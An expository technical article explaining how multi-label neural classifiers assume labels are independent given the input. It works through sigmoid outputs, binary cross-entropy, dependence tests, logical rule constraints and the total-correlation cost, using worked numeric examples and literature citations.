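# The conditional-independence assumption in multi-label neural classifiers

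## How a neural network assigns several labels to one input

Multi-label classification assigns one input any subset of a fixed list of labels. A news article on government reform can fall under politics, economics and society, and a photograph can show sky, sand and sea (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Binary Relevance for Multi-Label Learning*). The list can run to thousands of labels. MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records that researchers use to test automatic clinical coding (assigning standard medical codes to a patient's notes), has 8,921 labels, though no record has more than 80 of them, according to *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2024).

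For n labels, a label combination is a vector y = (y_1, …, y_n) in which y_i is 1 if label i is present and 0 if it is absent. There are 2^n label combinations, so twenty labels allow more than a million.

The more familiar task, multi-class classification, asks for exactly one class out of K. A network for that task computes a score s_k for every class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

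p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Every score appears in the softmax denominator, so the probabilities sum to one and a rise in one lowers the others. This suits classes that exclude each other, such as the ten handwritten digits. The usual training loss is categorical cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) derives this loss as the negative log-likelihood of a variable that takes one of K values. The labels sky and sea can both apply to the same input, so a network should be able to give both a probability near one, but softmax over the labels prevents this.

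A network could keep softmax by treating each combination of labels as its own class. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that a softmax over 2^n scores can represent any distribution over the combinations of n labels, but it needs a great many parameters. For the hospital records, the number of classes would have 2,686 digits. The standard network therefore predicts each label separately.

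### From input to label set

The first and by far the largest part of the network is the encoder. It takes the input x and computes a vector f(x) of d numbers, the shared features. In a recent image classifier, *Supervised Multilabel Image Classification Using Residual Networks with Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025), the encoder is a ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers; for text it is usually a language model. Each label then has its own weight vector w_i and offset b_i, which give it one linear score:

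s_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

The sigmoid function squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1:

p_i = σ(s_i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_i))

The sigmoid turns a score of 0 into 0.5, a score of 1.39 into 0.8 and a score of 0.41 into 0.6. The result, p_i, is the network's estimate of the per-label probability P(y_i = 1 | x), the probability that label i is present in this input, whatever the other labels are. The last step assigns every label whose p_i exceeds 0.5. These are the labels with positive scores, because the sigmoid is always increasing and equals 0.5 at zero.

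In this design, according to Grivas and colleagues, the encoder has to arrange inputs in feature space so that, for each label, a flat boundary separates the inputs that have the label from those that lack it; the output layer only supplies the n boundaries. Grivas and colleagues also report that this layer is the default for multi-label work in the Python libraries scikit-learn and Keras. To switch from one class to many labels, scikit-learn's user guide *Neural network models (supervised)* replaces softmax with a logistic function (another name for the sigmoid) for each class, then rounds the outputs at 0.5.

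Once the encoder has produced f(x), the network computes each label's score from f(x) alone, so the score for sky does not affect the score for sea.

### Where independence enters the training loss

A Bernoulli variable is a yes-or-no variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. If label i is such a variable with probability p_i, a single expression covers both of its values:

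P(y_i | x) = p_i^(y_i) · (1 − p_i)^(1 − y_i)

For y_i = 1 the second factor is 1 and the expression reduces to p_i; for y_i = 0 it reduces to 1 − p_i. Training by maximum likelihood means choosing the network's weights so that the observed label combinations are as probable as possible. That requires the probability of a whole combination, P(y | x), and the quickest way to obtain one is to multiply:

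P(y | x) = Π_i p_i^(y_i) · (1 − p_i)^(1 − y_i)

The multiplication is legitimate only if the labels are independent once the input is known. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log P(y | x) = −Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

Binary cross-entropy is the usual training loss for multi-label networks. If the network gives probability 0.8 to sky and 0.6 to sea, and the photograph shows sky but no sea, the loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.4, or about 0.22 + 0.92 = 1.14. This equals −log 0.32, the negative logarithm of the product 0.8 × 0.4.

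*Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (Bishop, 2006), a standard textbook, states the assumption explicitly. The derivation in its chapter *Neural Networks* begins with the words "If we assume that the class labels are independent, given the input vector". Programmers rarely see that sentence. The documentation page for PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss*, a function that combines the sigmoid and the loss, gives the multi-label formula for each class and doesn't mention independence. (By default the function averages the terms instead of adding them, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum.) A programmer can also reach the formula without the assumption, because setting up n yes-or-no problems and adding their losses gives the same sum and doesn't require writing down a joint distribution.

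During training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score s_i is p_i − y_i, which involves no other label. If the network assigns sea a probability of 0.6 and the photograph has no sea, the error signal at that score is 0.6, whether or not the prediction for sky was right. Labels affect one another's training only through the encoder, whose weight updates depend on the errors for all labels.

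### The factorised output

Multiplying the per-label probabilities assigns a probability to every label combination. With 0.8 for sky and 0.6 for sea, the probability is 0.48 for both labels, 0.32 for sky alone, 0.12 for sea alone, and 0.08 for neither.

| Sky | Sea | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| present | absent | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| absent | present | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
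| absent | absent | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.08 |

This kind of output is called a factorised output. Its n numbers determine the probabilities of all 2^n label combinations, whereas an unrestricted joint distribution has 2^n − 1 free parameters.

Two common ways to produce such an output are a shared-feature network and binary relevance, which trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. As Zhang and colleagues describe binary relevance, the training set for label i contains the original inputs with y_i as the only target. Any binary learning algorithm can fit a classifier to this set, and a new input receives every label whose classifier returns a positive score. If an annotator left label i blank for an input, that input is left out of the training set for label i but stays in the others. If all the scores are negative, the predicted set is empty, and one remedy is to assign the label with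 the highest score.

The two methods differ in how they learn features. Binary relevance trains the classifiers for sky and sea separately, so if both would benefit from detecting a horizon, each has to learn to do so by itself. In a shared network, one encoder serves both labels. Bishop draws this contrast between a two-layer network and a set of separate linear classifiers, and adds that sharing can reduce computation and improve performance on new inputs. The literature sometimes blurs the difference. *Assessing the Difficulty of Classifying ConceptNet Relations in a Multi-Label Classification Setting* (2019), a study of relations between everyday concepts, describes its sigmoid output as equivalent to an independent neural network for each label. This is accurate for the output but not for the features, because all the labels use the same hidden layer. A shared encoder can make each p_i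 a better estimate, but the only joint distribution that the p_i define by themselves is still their product.

### Two readings of the same numbers

A factorised output can be read as a claim about the joint distribution, namely that the probability of each label combination for this input equals the product in the table. Van Krieken and colleagues read it this way and call the claim the independence assumption. They study neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules. The product is part of the model's definition there, because training uses the probability that a whole label combination satisfies a rule. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats the assumption as a modelling choice that restricts the particular model using it and that other models in the field avoid. The same reading underlies a long-standing complaint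 about binary relevance. According to *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* (2015), multi-label researchers have generally refused to take the method seriously because it assumes independent labels.

Practitioners often describe labels as independent without needing that assumption. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), for example, models each emotion as an independent Bernoulli variable because the task is multi-label. Several emotions can occur in one text, which is a good reason to give up softmax, but labels that can occur together need not be independent. Joy and gratitude may well occur together more often than the product of their probabilities would predict. The assumption matters little in that work, however, because the targets, loss and further evaluation don't require the probability of a combination of emotions. The targets are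 the shares of annotators who chose each emotion, binary cross-entropy measures how close each p_i comes to its share, and the further evaluation applies thresholds to the emotions and computes F1 scores, which measure how well the assigned labels match the true ones.

That points to the other reading, on which the output is n separate estimates and no more. The case for it rests on a short calculation. Write q_i for the true per-label probability P(y_i = 1 | x). The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however strongly its terms depend on each other, so the expected loss for an input x is

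−Σ_i [ q_i log p_i + (1 − q_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

The expected binary cross-entropy depends on the true label distribution only through the true probabilities q_i of the individual labels given the input. Setting the derivative of each term to zero shows that the term is smallest when the predicted probability p_i equals q_i. The total is therefore lowest when every per-label probability is correct, even if the labels are dependent.

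Suppose that, for the photograph above, sea never appears without sky, and the true probabilities are 0.6 for both, 0.2 for sky alone, 0 for sea alone and 0.2 for neither. Sky is then present with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and sea with probability 0.6, as in the table. The expected loss is the same under the two joint distributions for any p_1 and p_2. Training therefore leads to the correct probabilities, 0.8 and 0.6, in either case, but this loss cannot distinguish the two distributions, even with more data.

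Statisticians know the same construction as a composite likelihood, which replaces an intractable likelihood with a product of simpler pieces. Varin, Reid and Firth (2011) survey these methods in *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods*. The simplest multiplies the distributions of the single variables as if they were independent, an assumption called "working independence". It allows inference about each variable separately, but not about how the variables depend on each other. According to *Adjusted composite likelihood for robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (2021), the assumption "can be wrong without affecting the consistency of estimators", meaning that estimates still approach the true values as the data grow. However, the usual standard errors can then be wrong. If two labels always agree, for example, the product counts each observation twice, so Varin and colleagues use a formula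 for standard errors that allows for dependence. Users of neural classifiers seldom compute these standard errors, so the problem rarely affects them.

According to *Robustness properties of marginal composite likelihood estimators* (2014), the guarantee holds only if the model for each single variable is correctly specified, though the model for all of them together can be wrong. The paper constructs a case with incorrect single-variable models in which ordinary maximum likelihood still finds the right answer but the product of simpler pieces does not. For a neural network, this requires that the encoder and output layer be able to represent the true q_i for every input. A network with too few features may be unable to do so, and one with too little training data may fail to learn values it could represent. Either failure makes the per-label probabilities wrong, but the independence assumption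 is not the cause.

The two readings have the same consequences as long as each p_i is used only for questions about its own label. For example, the probability that this photograph contains sea is 0.6 under either joint distribution, so assigning the label is the better guess. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) states more generally that thresholding the per-label probabilities gives the lowest expected fraction of wrong labels, whether or not the labels are independent.

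The assumption matters once someone combines the estimates. If a photo archive uses the factorised output to compute the probability that a picture shows sky, sea or both, it gets 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, while the true value in the dependent case is 0.80. For sea without sky, the product gives 0.12, although that combination never occurs. Thresholding leads to a less visible way of combining estimates, because it produces n separate decisions that a user normally reads together as one description of the input. No step compares one decision with another, so the description can contradict itself even when every step above works correctly.

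## Dependence across a dataset and dependence given one input

In a collection of holiday photographs, sky and sea appear together more often than the product of their separate frequencies would predict. It is tempting to conclude that a factorised output must misdescribe such a collection. That does not follow, because the independence assumption concerns one photograph at a time, while the co-occurrence is a fact about all of them together. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, define the two kinds of dependence separately. Labels are marginally independent if, for every label combination,

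P(y) = Π_i P(y_i)

where the probabilities refer to the whole population of inputs. They are conditionally independent given x if

P(y | x) = Π_i P(y_i | x)

A factorised output requires only the second equation to hold. P(y) is the mean of P(y | x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. An average of products generally does not equal the product of the averages, so either equation can hold without the other.

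### Neither kind implies the other

Dembczyński and colleagues give an example for each direction. In the first, two labels follow the same logistic model,

P(y_i = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ g(x)))

where g is some function of the input and φ controls how close the probabilities come to 0 or 1. Given x, chance settles each label separately, so the labels are conditionally independent by construction. Suppose the model gives both labels a probability of 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the other half. Both labels are then present with probability 0.81 in the first half and 0.01 in the second, which averages to 0.41. Each label has an overall frequency of 0.5, so marginal independence would require 0.25. With a larger φ the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.01, and the average would rise to 0.49. In the limit the two labels always agree.

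*Learning label-label correlations in Extreme Multi-label Classification via Label Features* (2024) describes a similar case from web search. The labels "2022 events in France" and "2022 elections in France" tend to apply to the same queries. But given the query "2022 French presidential election", knowing that one label applies provides no further information about whether the other does.

The second example has one binary feature x, with both values equally common. The labels are equal when x = 0 and opposite when x = 1.

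| Input | Both labels | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whole dataset | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Across the whole dataset, the two labels are independent and each is positive half the time, but given x, either label determines the other. The correct probability for each label is 0.5 for every input, so a factorised output assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations and puts half of its probability on combinations that never occur for that input.

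The law of total covariance, a standard identity in probability, accounts for both examples. With q_i(x) for the true per-label probability,

Cov(y_1, y_2) = E[Cov(y_1, y_2 | x)] + Cov(q_1(x), q_2(x))

The first term is the average conditional covariance, and the second measures how much the two per-label probabilities vary together across inputs. In the logistic example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. In the other example, the conditional covariance is 0.25 for x = 0 and −0.25 for x = 1, so the first term averages to zero. The second term is also zero because the per-label probabilities are the same for both inputs.

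Label counts in the training data estimate only the total covariance between labels across the dataset. A network with a factorised output can fully reproduce the part of this covariance that arises because label probabilities vary between inputs. For example, if it outputs 0.9 for both labels on half of the inputs and 0.1 for both on the rest, it implies the observed co-occurrence of 0.41. Frequent co-occurrence therefore does not prove that the product is wrong, nor does a lack of correlation prove that it is right. A better check compares the observed co-occurrence with the average of p_1 · p_2 over the inputs. This can still mislead, because badly estimated probabilities also produce a discrepancy and conditional covariances of opposite sign cancel in the average.

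### Similar signals and shared errors

Dembczyński and colleagues trace the two kinds of dependence to different parts of a model. They write each label as

y_i = h_i(x) + ε_i(x)

The structural part h_i(x) is a fixed rule that returns 0 or 1 for each input. The random error ε_i(x) is 0 when the rule is correct, 1 when it misses a label that is present, and −1 when it assigns one that is absent. In ordinary regression the errors average to zero at every x, but here they usually can't, because all nonzero errors at a given x have the same sign.

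In their third example, the inputs are spread evenly over a square. The first label is present to the right of a vertical line through the centre, and the second has the same boundary rotated by an angle α. Independent errors then flip each label with probability 0.1. When α = 0, the boundaries coincide and the labels agree for 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of inputs. When α is a right angle, the labels agree for half of the inputs, as unrelated labels would. (The paper gives this angle as π, but that would make the labels opposites before the errors.) The marginal dependence changes a great deal with α, but the labels are conditionally independent given the input at every angle.

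Now suppose the errors are identical, so both labels flip together or not at all. For an input where both rules return 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| First label | Second label | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| present | absent | 0.09 | 0 |
| absent | present | 0.09 | 0 |
| absent | absent | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Each label still has a probability of 0.9, so binary cross-entropy again cannot distinguish the two cases.

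The paper's Proposition 1 states that, in general, labels are conditionally dependent given x if and only if their errors are. Once x is fixed, each label equals its error plus the constant h_i(x), and adding constants doesn't change whether variables are dependent. The proposition also expresses dependence as an inequality, E[ε_1 ⋯ ε_n] ≠ E[ε_1] ⋯ E[ε_n], but this version is reliable only for two labels. If a third label never has an error at x, both sides are zero even when the first two errors are dependent.

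According to Dembczyński and colleagues, marginal dependence between labels comes mainly from similarity in their structural parts, although dependent errors can add to it. This similarity is useful in training. If two labels have the same h, a learner can pool their training examples into one dataset of twice the size, which reduces the variance of the estimate. If the structural parts are only similar, pooling also introduces bias, so it helps only while the reduction in variance is larger. A shared encoder is a milder form of pooling. It lets the network use marginal dependence to improve its per-label probabilities without modeling the joint distribution.

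### Given the input or given the features

If x fully determines the labels, they are independent given x, however strict the rules that connect them. P(y | x) is then 1 for a single combination of labels, each per-label probability is 0 or 1, and the product of these probabilities is also 1 for that combination. For example, a sharp photograph of a traffic light shows that the lamp is red and not green, and the factorised output can represent this exactly.

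The output layer, however, receives the encoder's output f(x), not x. Suppose the encoder shrinks the photograph until the colour of the lamp is lost. If red and green lights are equally common among photographs with the same features, the correct distribution given f(x) is 0.5 for red alone and 0.5 for green alone. Each label then has probability 0.5, so multiplying the per-label probabilities gives 0.25 for a lamp that is both red and green. The labels are dependent given f(x) because P(y | f(x)) averages P(y | x) over all inputs with those features, just as P(y) averages it over the dataset. If the encoder returned the same vector for every input, P(y | f(x)) would equal P(y).

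A better encoder would fix this case. It would not help if the camera had blurred the picture or a lorry had hidden the lamp, because the information would then be missing from x itself and the labels would be dependent given x. An encoder that loses information can also hide dependence. In the example with equal and opposite labels, an encoder that discards x makes the labels independent given the features.

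Papers disagree about how often labels are independent given the input. *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* argues that they can be, given a sufficiently powerful inner layer. Huang, Jia and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Escaping from Class Dependency Modeling for Multi-Dimensional Classification*, call the assumption "rarely tenable" in a related task, where each input has one value for each of several class variables, such as texture and style. They correctly point out that a deterministic encoder f cannot change the dependence given x, because x determines f(x). They also suggest that the joint distribution and the product are unlikely to match unless the class variables are uncorrelated, but the logistic example shows that correlation does not determine whether they match. A powerful encoder removes dependence that comes from discarded information, but not uncertainty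 that the labels share because the input itself is ambiguous.

### Comparing classifiers with and without the other labels

A chi-squared test on a table of label co-occurrences detects only marginal dependence. To look for conditional dependence, researchers often train two classifiers for the same label, one given only x and the other given x and the true values of other labels. If the label is independent of those labels given x, the second classifier should do no better than the first on new data.

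*Exploiting label dependencies for improved sample complexity* (2013) tested pairs of labels in benchmark datasets for both marginal and conditional dependence. According to Loza Mencía, Fürnkranz and colleagues in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018), more pairs were marginally dependent than conditionally dependent, and modelling marginal dependence improved predictions more. They caution that the second finding is specific to a method that uses dependence to divide the labels into smaller groups.

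Touw and van de Velden (2024), in *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification*, give the second classifier all the other labels at once and use the gain in performance as a score. They tested whether the score predicts when a classifier chain network, which feeds each label's predicted probability into the predictions for later labels, gets fewer labels wrong than binary relevance. On data from 100 randomly generated models with six labels, the rank correlation between the score and the network's advantage was 0.79. For three measures that ignore x, the correlation was between −0.15 and 0.03.

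The score clearly predicts when a chain helps, but this experiment does not show that the score detects conditional dependence. By default, the simulations compute every label's probability from x before drawing any label, which makes the labels independent given x, and the paper mentions no exception for the 100 models. The chain probably helps because some probabilities follow a curve in x that the logistic regressions cannot fit, and the other labels carry information about that curve.

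*Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* shows the same effect in a small example. Its three labels are the logical functions OR, AND and XOR of two input bits, so the input determines them all. Logistic regression can't compute XOR from the bits, but it can from the OR and AND labels, because XOR is true exactly when OR is true and AND is false. Separate logistic regressions predicted all three labels correctly for 47% of inputs. When they were given a random nonlinear expansion of the bits instead, they predicted all three correctly for every input, and the apparent dependence disappeared. The paper compares this to two people tagging photographs, one for beaches and one for urban scenes. If the first person does better after seeing the second's tags, the first may not be good at recognising beaches.

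The comparison can also miss real dependence. If two labels are equal when x = 0 and opposite when x = 1, the first label is the XOR of x and the second, so a logistic regression on x and the second label cannot predict it. Testing labels in pairs misses dependence that appears only among three or more labels together. Counting wrong labels misses dependence that changes a probability from 0.7 to 0.9, for example, because the predicted label stays the same.

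The score can be hard to interpret on real data. For 593 sound clips tagged with six emotions, Touw and van de Velden obtained 0.065, which they take as a sign of correlation that the sound features do not fully explain. Yet the labels quiet-still and relaxing-calm have a correlation of 0.30 across the clips, and the direct effect between them was slightly negative once the model included those features.

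### Modelling the conditional covariance

Another approach estimates the conditional covariance of two labels,

ρ(x) = P(y_1 = 1, y_2 = 1 | x) − P(y_1 = 1 | x) · P(y_2 = 1 | x)

which is zero exactly when they are independent given x. Park and Read (2025), in *Estimating Conditional Covariance between labels for Multilabel Data*, tested three models for this purpose. The multivariate probit model treats the labels as the signs of correlated normal variables. The multivariate Bernoulli model includes a term for the interaction between the labels, and the staged logit model checks whether the probability of both labels together departs from the product of two fitted logistic regressions.

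The generated datasets had two labels and one binary input, with 500 cases for each input value. The tests used the 5% significance level. The table gives the range across the three models when the true covariance was the same for both input values.

| True covariance | Tests that found covariance | Tests that wrongly found it to vary with x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4–6% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 14–17% | 5% |
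| 0.04 | 95–96% | 6–13% |
| 0.09 | 100% | 11–27% |

All three models usually missed the weak covariance of 0.01. They also falsely indicated variation because none of them estimates ρ directly. For example, with ρ fixed at 0.09 and the first label's probability at 0.5, raising the second label's probability from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the Bernoulli model's interaction term from 1.91 to 1.51. This matters less for a factorised output, which requires only zero covariance, because zero covariance corresponds to no dependence in all three models. Park and Read deliberately reported no results on real data, where the true conditional covariance is unknown.

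In *MLCBART*, Tian, Chipman and Loughin (2026) replace the simple input models with flexible regression trees and estimate the correlation that remains between the normal variables behind the labels. They interpret this correlation as the combined effect of all unobserved factors, but note that the estimate also includes any systematic error in the trees. In their simulations, a true correlation of 0.9 was estimated at 0.82 on average when the input was weakly informative and at 0.52 when it was strongly informative. An input that nearly determines the labels leaves few errors from which to estimate a correlation.

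Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, without further assumptions, a test for continuous variables that keeps its false-alarm rate below a chosen level for every conditionally independent distribution cannot detect any form of dependence at a rate above that level. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) shows that the result also covers discrete variables such as labels, as long as the conditioning variable is continuous. An informal argument makes this plausible. If no two inputs are identical, each x has only one observed label combination, so some function, however erratic, maps every input in the dataset to its combination. Labels that are a function of x are conditionally independent given x, so the data alone can't rule out conditional independence.

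The difficulty disappears when x takes only a few discrete values, as in Park and Read's experiment, because many cases then share the same input. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists assumptions that make testing possible for continuous inputs, including a known parametric model and probabilities that change smoothly with x. For images and text, a finding of conditional dependence therefore depends partly on how smooth one assumes those probabilities are. Labelling the same input several times independently would give more direct evidence, but a standard training set has only one label combination per input.

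## What a product of separate probabilities cannot express

Even if a network estimates each label's probability perfectly, multiplying those probabilities can give the wrong probability for a combination of labels. The size of this error is determined entirely by how the labels depend on each other given the input.

### Counting the free numbers

For each input with n binary labels, a factorised output has n free numbers. An unrestricted joint distribution has 2^n − 1, one fewer than the number of label combinations because the probabilities sum to one. The missing numbers describe dependence among the labels, and only some of them are pairwise covariances.

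| Labels | Per-label probabilities | Covariances of pairs | Dependence among three or more labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 968 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,365 | 1,048,575 |

With two labels, the separate probabilities p_1 and p_2 leave out only one number, the conditional covariance ρ. The probability that both labels are present is p_1 · p_2 + ρ, and the probabilities of the other three combinations follow from p_1, p_2 and ρ. A factorised output sets ρ to zero for every input. Van Krieken and colleagues draw the joint distributions of two labels as a solid tetrahedron with one corner for each combination, and the factorised outputs form only a curved surface inside it.

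To judge whether the loss of expressiveness matters, it is more useful to ask which distributions a factorised output cannot represent than to count its free parameters. A softmax over two classes, red and green, has one free parameter, while a factorised output for two labels has two. Yet only the softmax can exactly represent "red only or green only, with equal probability".

### A light that is either red or green

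Van Krieken and colleagues use the example of a traffic light, with the rule that the red and green lamps are never on together. Suppose again that "red only" and "green only" each have probability 0.5, but now conditional on the input. The best factorised output is then 0.5 for each lamp.

| Red | Green | True probability | Best product |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 | 0.25 |
| on | off | 0.5 | 0.25 |
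| off | on | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| off | off | 0 | 0.25 |

The product assigns a quarter of the probability to the combination that the rule forbids, and another quarter to a dark traffic light, which the rule allows but this input excludes.

The network could make the forbidden combination less likely by giving one colour a higher probability than the other. With 0.9 for red and 0.1 for green, the predicted probability of both lamps being on falls from 0.25 to 0.09. But "green only", which is correct half the time, gets a probability of 0.01, and the expected loss rises from 2 bits to 3.47 (using base-2 logarithms). Training on binary cross-entropy therefore pushes both probabilities back towards 0.5.

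Machine translation has the same problem. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers*, studied translation models that predict all the words of a sentence at once, each independently given the source sentence. If a phrase has two good translations, a model with the right probability for every word can mix them, for example by producing "no course" instead of "no problem". A model that commits to one translation produces coherent text but has a worse likelihood. In their experiments, a training method that improved the translations gave a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) about ten times that of ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

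### Which combinations a product must allow

The traffic light example illustrates a general result. A factorised output gives a label combination positive probability if and only if the combination includes every label with probability exactly 1 and excludes every label with probability exactly 0.

The probability of a combination is a product with one factor for each label: p_i if the label is present and 1 − p_i if it is absent. If the combination contradicts a label whose p_i is 0 or 1, that label's factor is 0 and so is the product. If it contradicts none, the factors for those labels are all 1. Every other label has a p_i strictly between 0 and 1, so its factor is positive whether the label is present or absent, and the product is positive too. An output with k such labels therefore gives positive probability to exactly 2^k combinations, one for each way of marking those k labels present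 or absent.

The output is therefore certain to satisfy a rule only if all 2^k combinations satisfy it, so the labels whose values are certain must guarantee the rule whatever values the others take. Logicians call such a partial assignment an implicant of the rule. For example, "red is off" is an implicant of "not both red and green", because the rule then holds whether green is on or off. Theorem 4.3 of van Krieken and colleagues states that a factorised output gives zero probability to forbidden combinations if and only if the values that are certain form an implicant of the rule.

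The traffic-light rule has five implicants: "red is off", "green is off", and the three complete combinations that the rule allows. An implicant is prime if it stops being an implicant when any of its values is dropped, so only "red is off" and "green is off" are prime. The prime implicants describe every factorised output that obeys the rule. In a square with coordinates p_red and p_green, these outputs lie on the two edges where one coordinate is zero, while the output for the ambiguous light lies at the centre. Van Krieken and colleagues cite rules over n labels for which the number of prime implicants grows at least as fast as 3^n / n, which eventually exceeds the number of label combinations.

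A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1 at a finite score, so, apart from rounding, a real network gives every combination some probability. The theorem still holds approximately. If the probability that both lamps are on, p_red · p_green, is below 0.01, then at least one of the two factors must be below 0.1, so the network can nearly obey the rule only if it is nearly certain about one of the lamps.

### Four kinds of rule

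How much certainty a rule demands depends on its form.

| Rule | What the output must be certain of | Most labels it can be unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| At most one of n labels | n − 1 labels are absent | 1 |
| Sea implies sky | Sea is absent, or sky is present | 1 |
| Exactly one of n labels | The value of every label | 0 |
| An even number of n labels | The value of every label | 0 |

Mutual exclusion allows at most one label to be present. If a factorised output gives two labels probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, it also gives positive probability to both being present, which the rule forbids. It can therefore represent uncertainty about whether an animal is a cat, but it cannot represent uncertainty between cat and dog without allowing for the animal to be both.

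If sea never appears without sky, then sea implies sky, and only sea without sky violates that implication. The output for the earlier photograph gave both labels probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it also gave sea without sky a positive probability, 0.12. Label hierarchies consist of such implications. If every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, an output that gives any two of these three labels probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 also gives some probability to a contradiction, such as a dog that is not a mammal.

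If exactly one label must apply, changing any single label turns an allowed combination into a forbidden one. A factorised output can therefore rule out every forbidden combination only by giving each label a probability of 0 or 1. Suppose there are ten labels, all equally likely. The best factorised output gives each a probability of 0.1, so the probability that exactly one is present is 0.9^9, or about 0.39. The product gives 0.35 to no label and 0.26 to two or more, so 61% of its probability breaks the rule. Softmax always satisfies the rule because it assigns probability only to the ten allowed combinations.

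A parity rule requires an even or an odd number of labels to be present, so changing any one label breaks it. For two labels, odd parity means that exactly one label is present. For twenty labels, even parity allows 524,288 combinations, but a factorised output that always satisfies the rule must put all its probability on one of them.

A rule that only fixes certain labels, such as "the photograph shows sky", causes no such difficulty. The classifier must give each of those labels a probability of 0 or 1, but it can give the other labels any probability.

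### Three labels that are independent in pairs

Parity also shows why correlations between pairs of labels do not capture all dependence. Suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end of the hall and is on when exactly one switch is up. The three labels are "first switch up", "second switch up" and "lamp on", and the number of labels present is always even. If the input reveals nothing about any of them, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the probabilities are as follows.

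| First switch up | Second switch up | Lamp on | True probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| each of the other four combinations | | | 0 | 0.125 |

Each label is present with probability 0.5, and any two are present together with probability 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5. Every pair is therefore independent, yet any two labels determine the third. The product assigns half its probability to states that the wiring makes impossible.

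The conditional covariance that Park and Read estimate is zero here for all three pairs. A distribution over three labels has seven free parameters, and the dependence lies entirely in the one that is neither a per-label probability nor a pairwise covariance. If n labels follow an even-parity rule, any n − 1 of them can be independent, so only a check on all n together would reveal the rule.

### The cost in cross-entropy

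Information theory gives the exact price of the missing dependence. For one fixed input x, the expected binary cross-entropy L is lowest when every p_i equals the true per-label probability q_i. Each label then contributes its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label is:

H(y_i | x) = −q_i log q_i − (1 − q_i) log(1 − q_i)

The lowest achievable loss is therefore the sum of these entropies. A model that could represent any joint distribution would do at least as well, since its lowest expected loss is the joint entropy:

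H(y | x) = −Σ_y P(y | x) log P(y | x)

The gap between the two is the total correlation:

TC(x) = Σ_i H(y_i | x) − H(y | x)

Rearranging gives the result:

lowest binary cross-entropy = H(y | x) + TC(x)

Total correlation is also the average of log [ P(y | x) / Π_i P(y_i | x) ] over the true label combinations, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum and each term averages to one label's entropy. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so total correlation is zero exactly when the labels are independent given x.

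For the traffic light, each lamp has an entropy of 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits. The joint entropy is only 1 bit because there are two equally likely combinations. The total correlation is the difference, 1 bit or 0.693 nats. Equivalently, the observed combination has a probability of 0.5 under the true distribution and 0.25 under the best product.

A network with imperfect probabilities pays a further amount:

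L = H(y | x) + TC(x) + Σ_i KL(q_i ‖ p_i)

The last sum measures the error in the per-label probabilities. When the network gives red 0.9 and green 0.1, its loss is 3.47 bits, of which 1 bit comes from unavoidable uncertainty, 1 bit from the independence assumption and 1.47 bits from bad estimates. More data or a better encoder can reduce the estimation error, but for a given input neither changes TC(x). Huang and colleagues prove the same lower limit for translation and stress that it depends on the data distribution, not on the model's parameters or training method. *Path-Dependent Denoising* (2026) derives the identity for language models that fill in several words at once. *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (2026) credits total correlation to Watanabe (1960) and uses it to bound how many rounds such a model needs.

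The cost varies widely between distributions. The table gives entropies in bits.

| True distribution | Sum of label entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation | Product's probability for combinations that never occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only, for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red only or green only, 0.5 each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Red only, green only or neither, 1/3 each | 1.837 | 1.585 | 0.252 | 0.11 |
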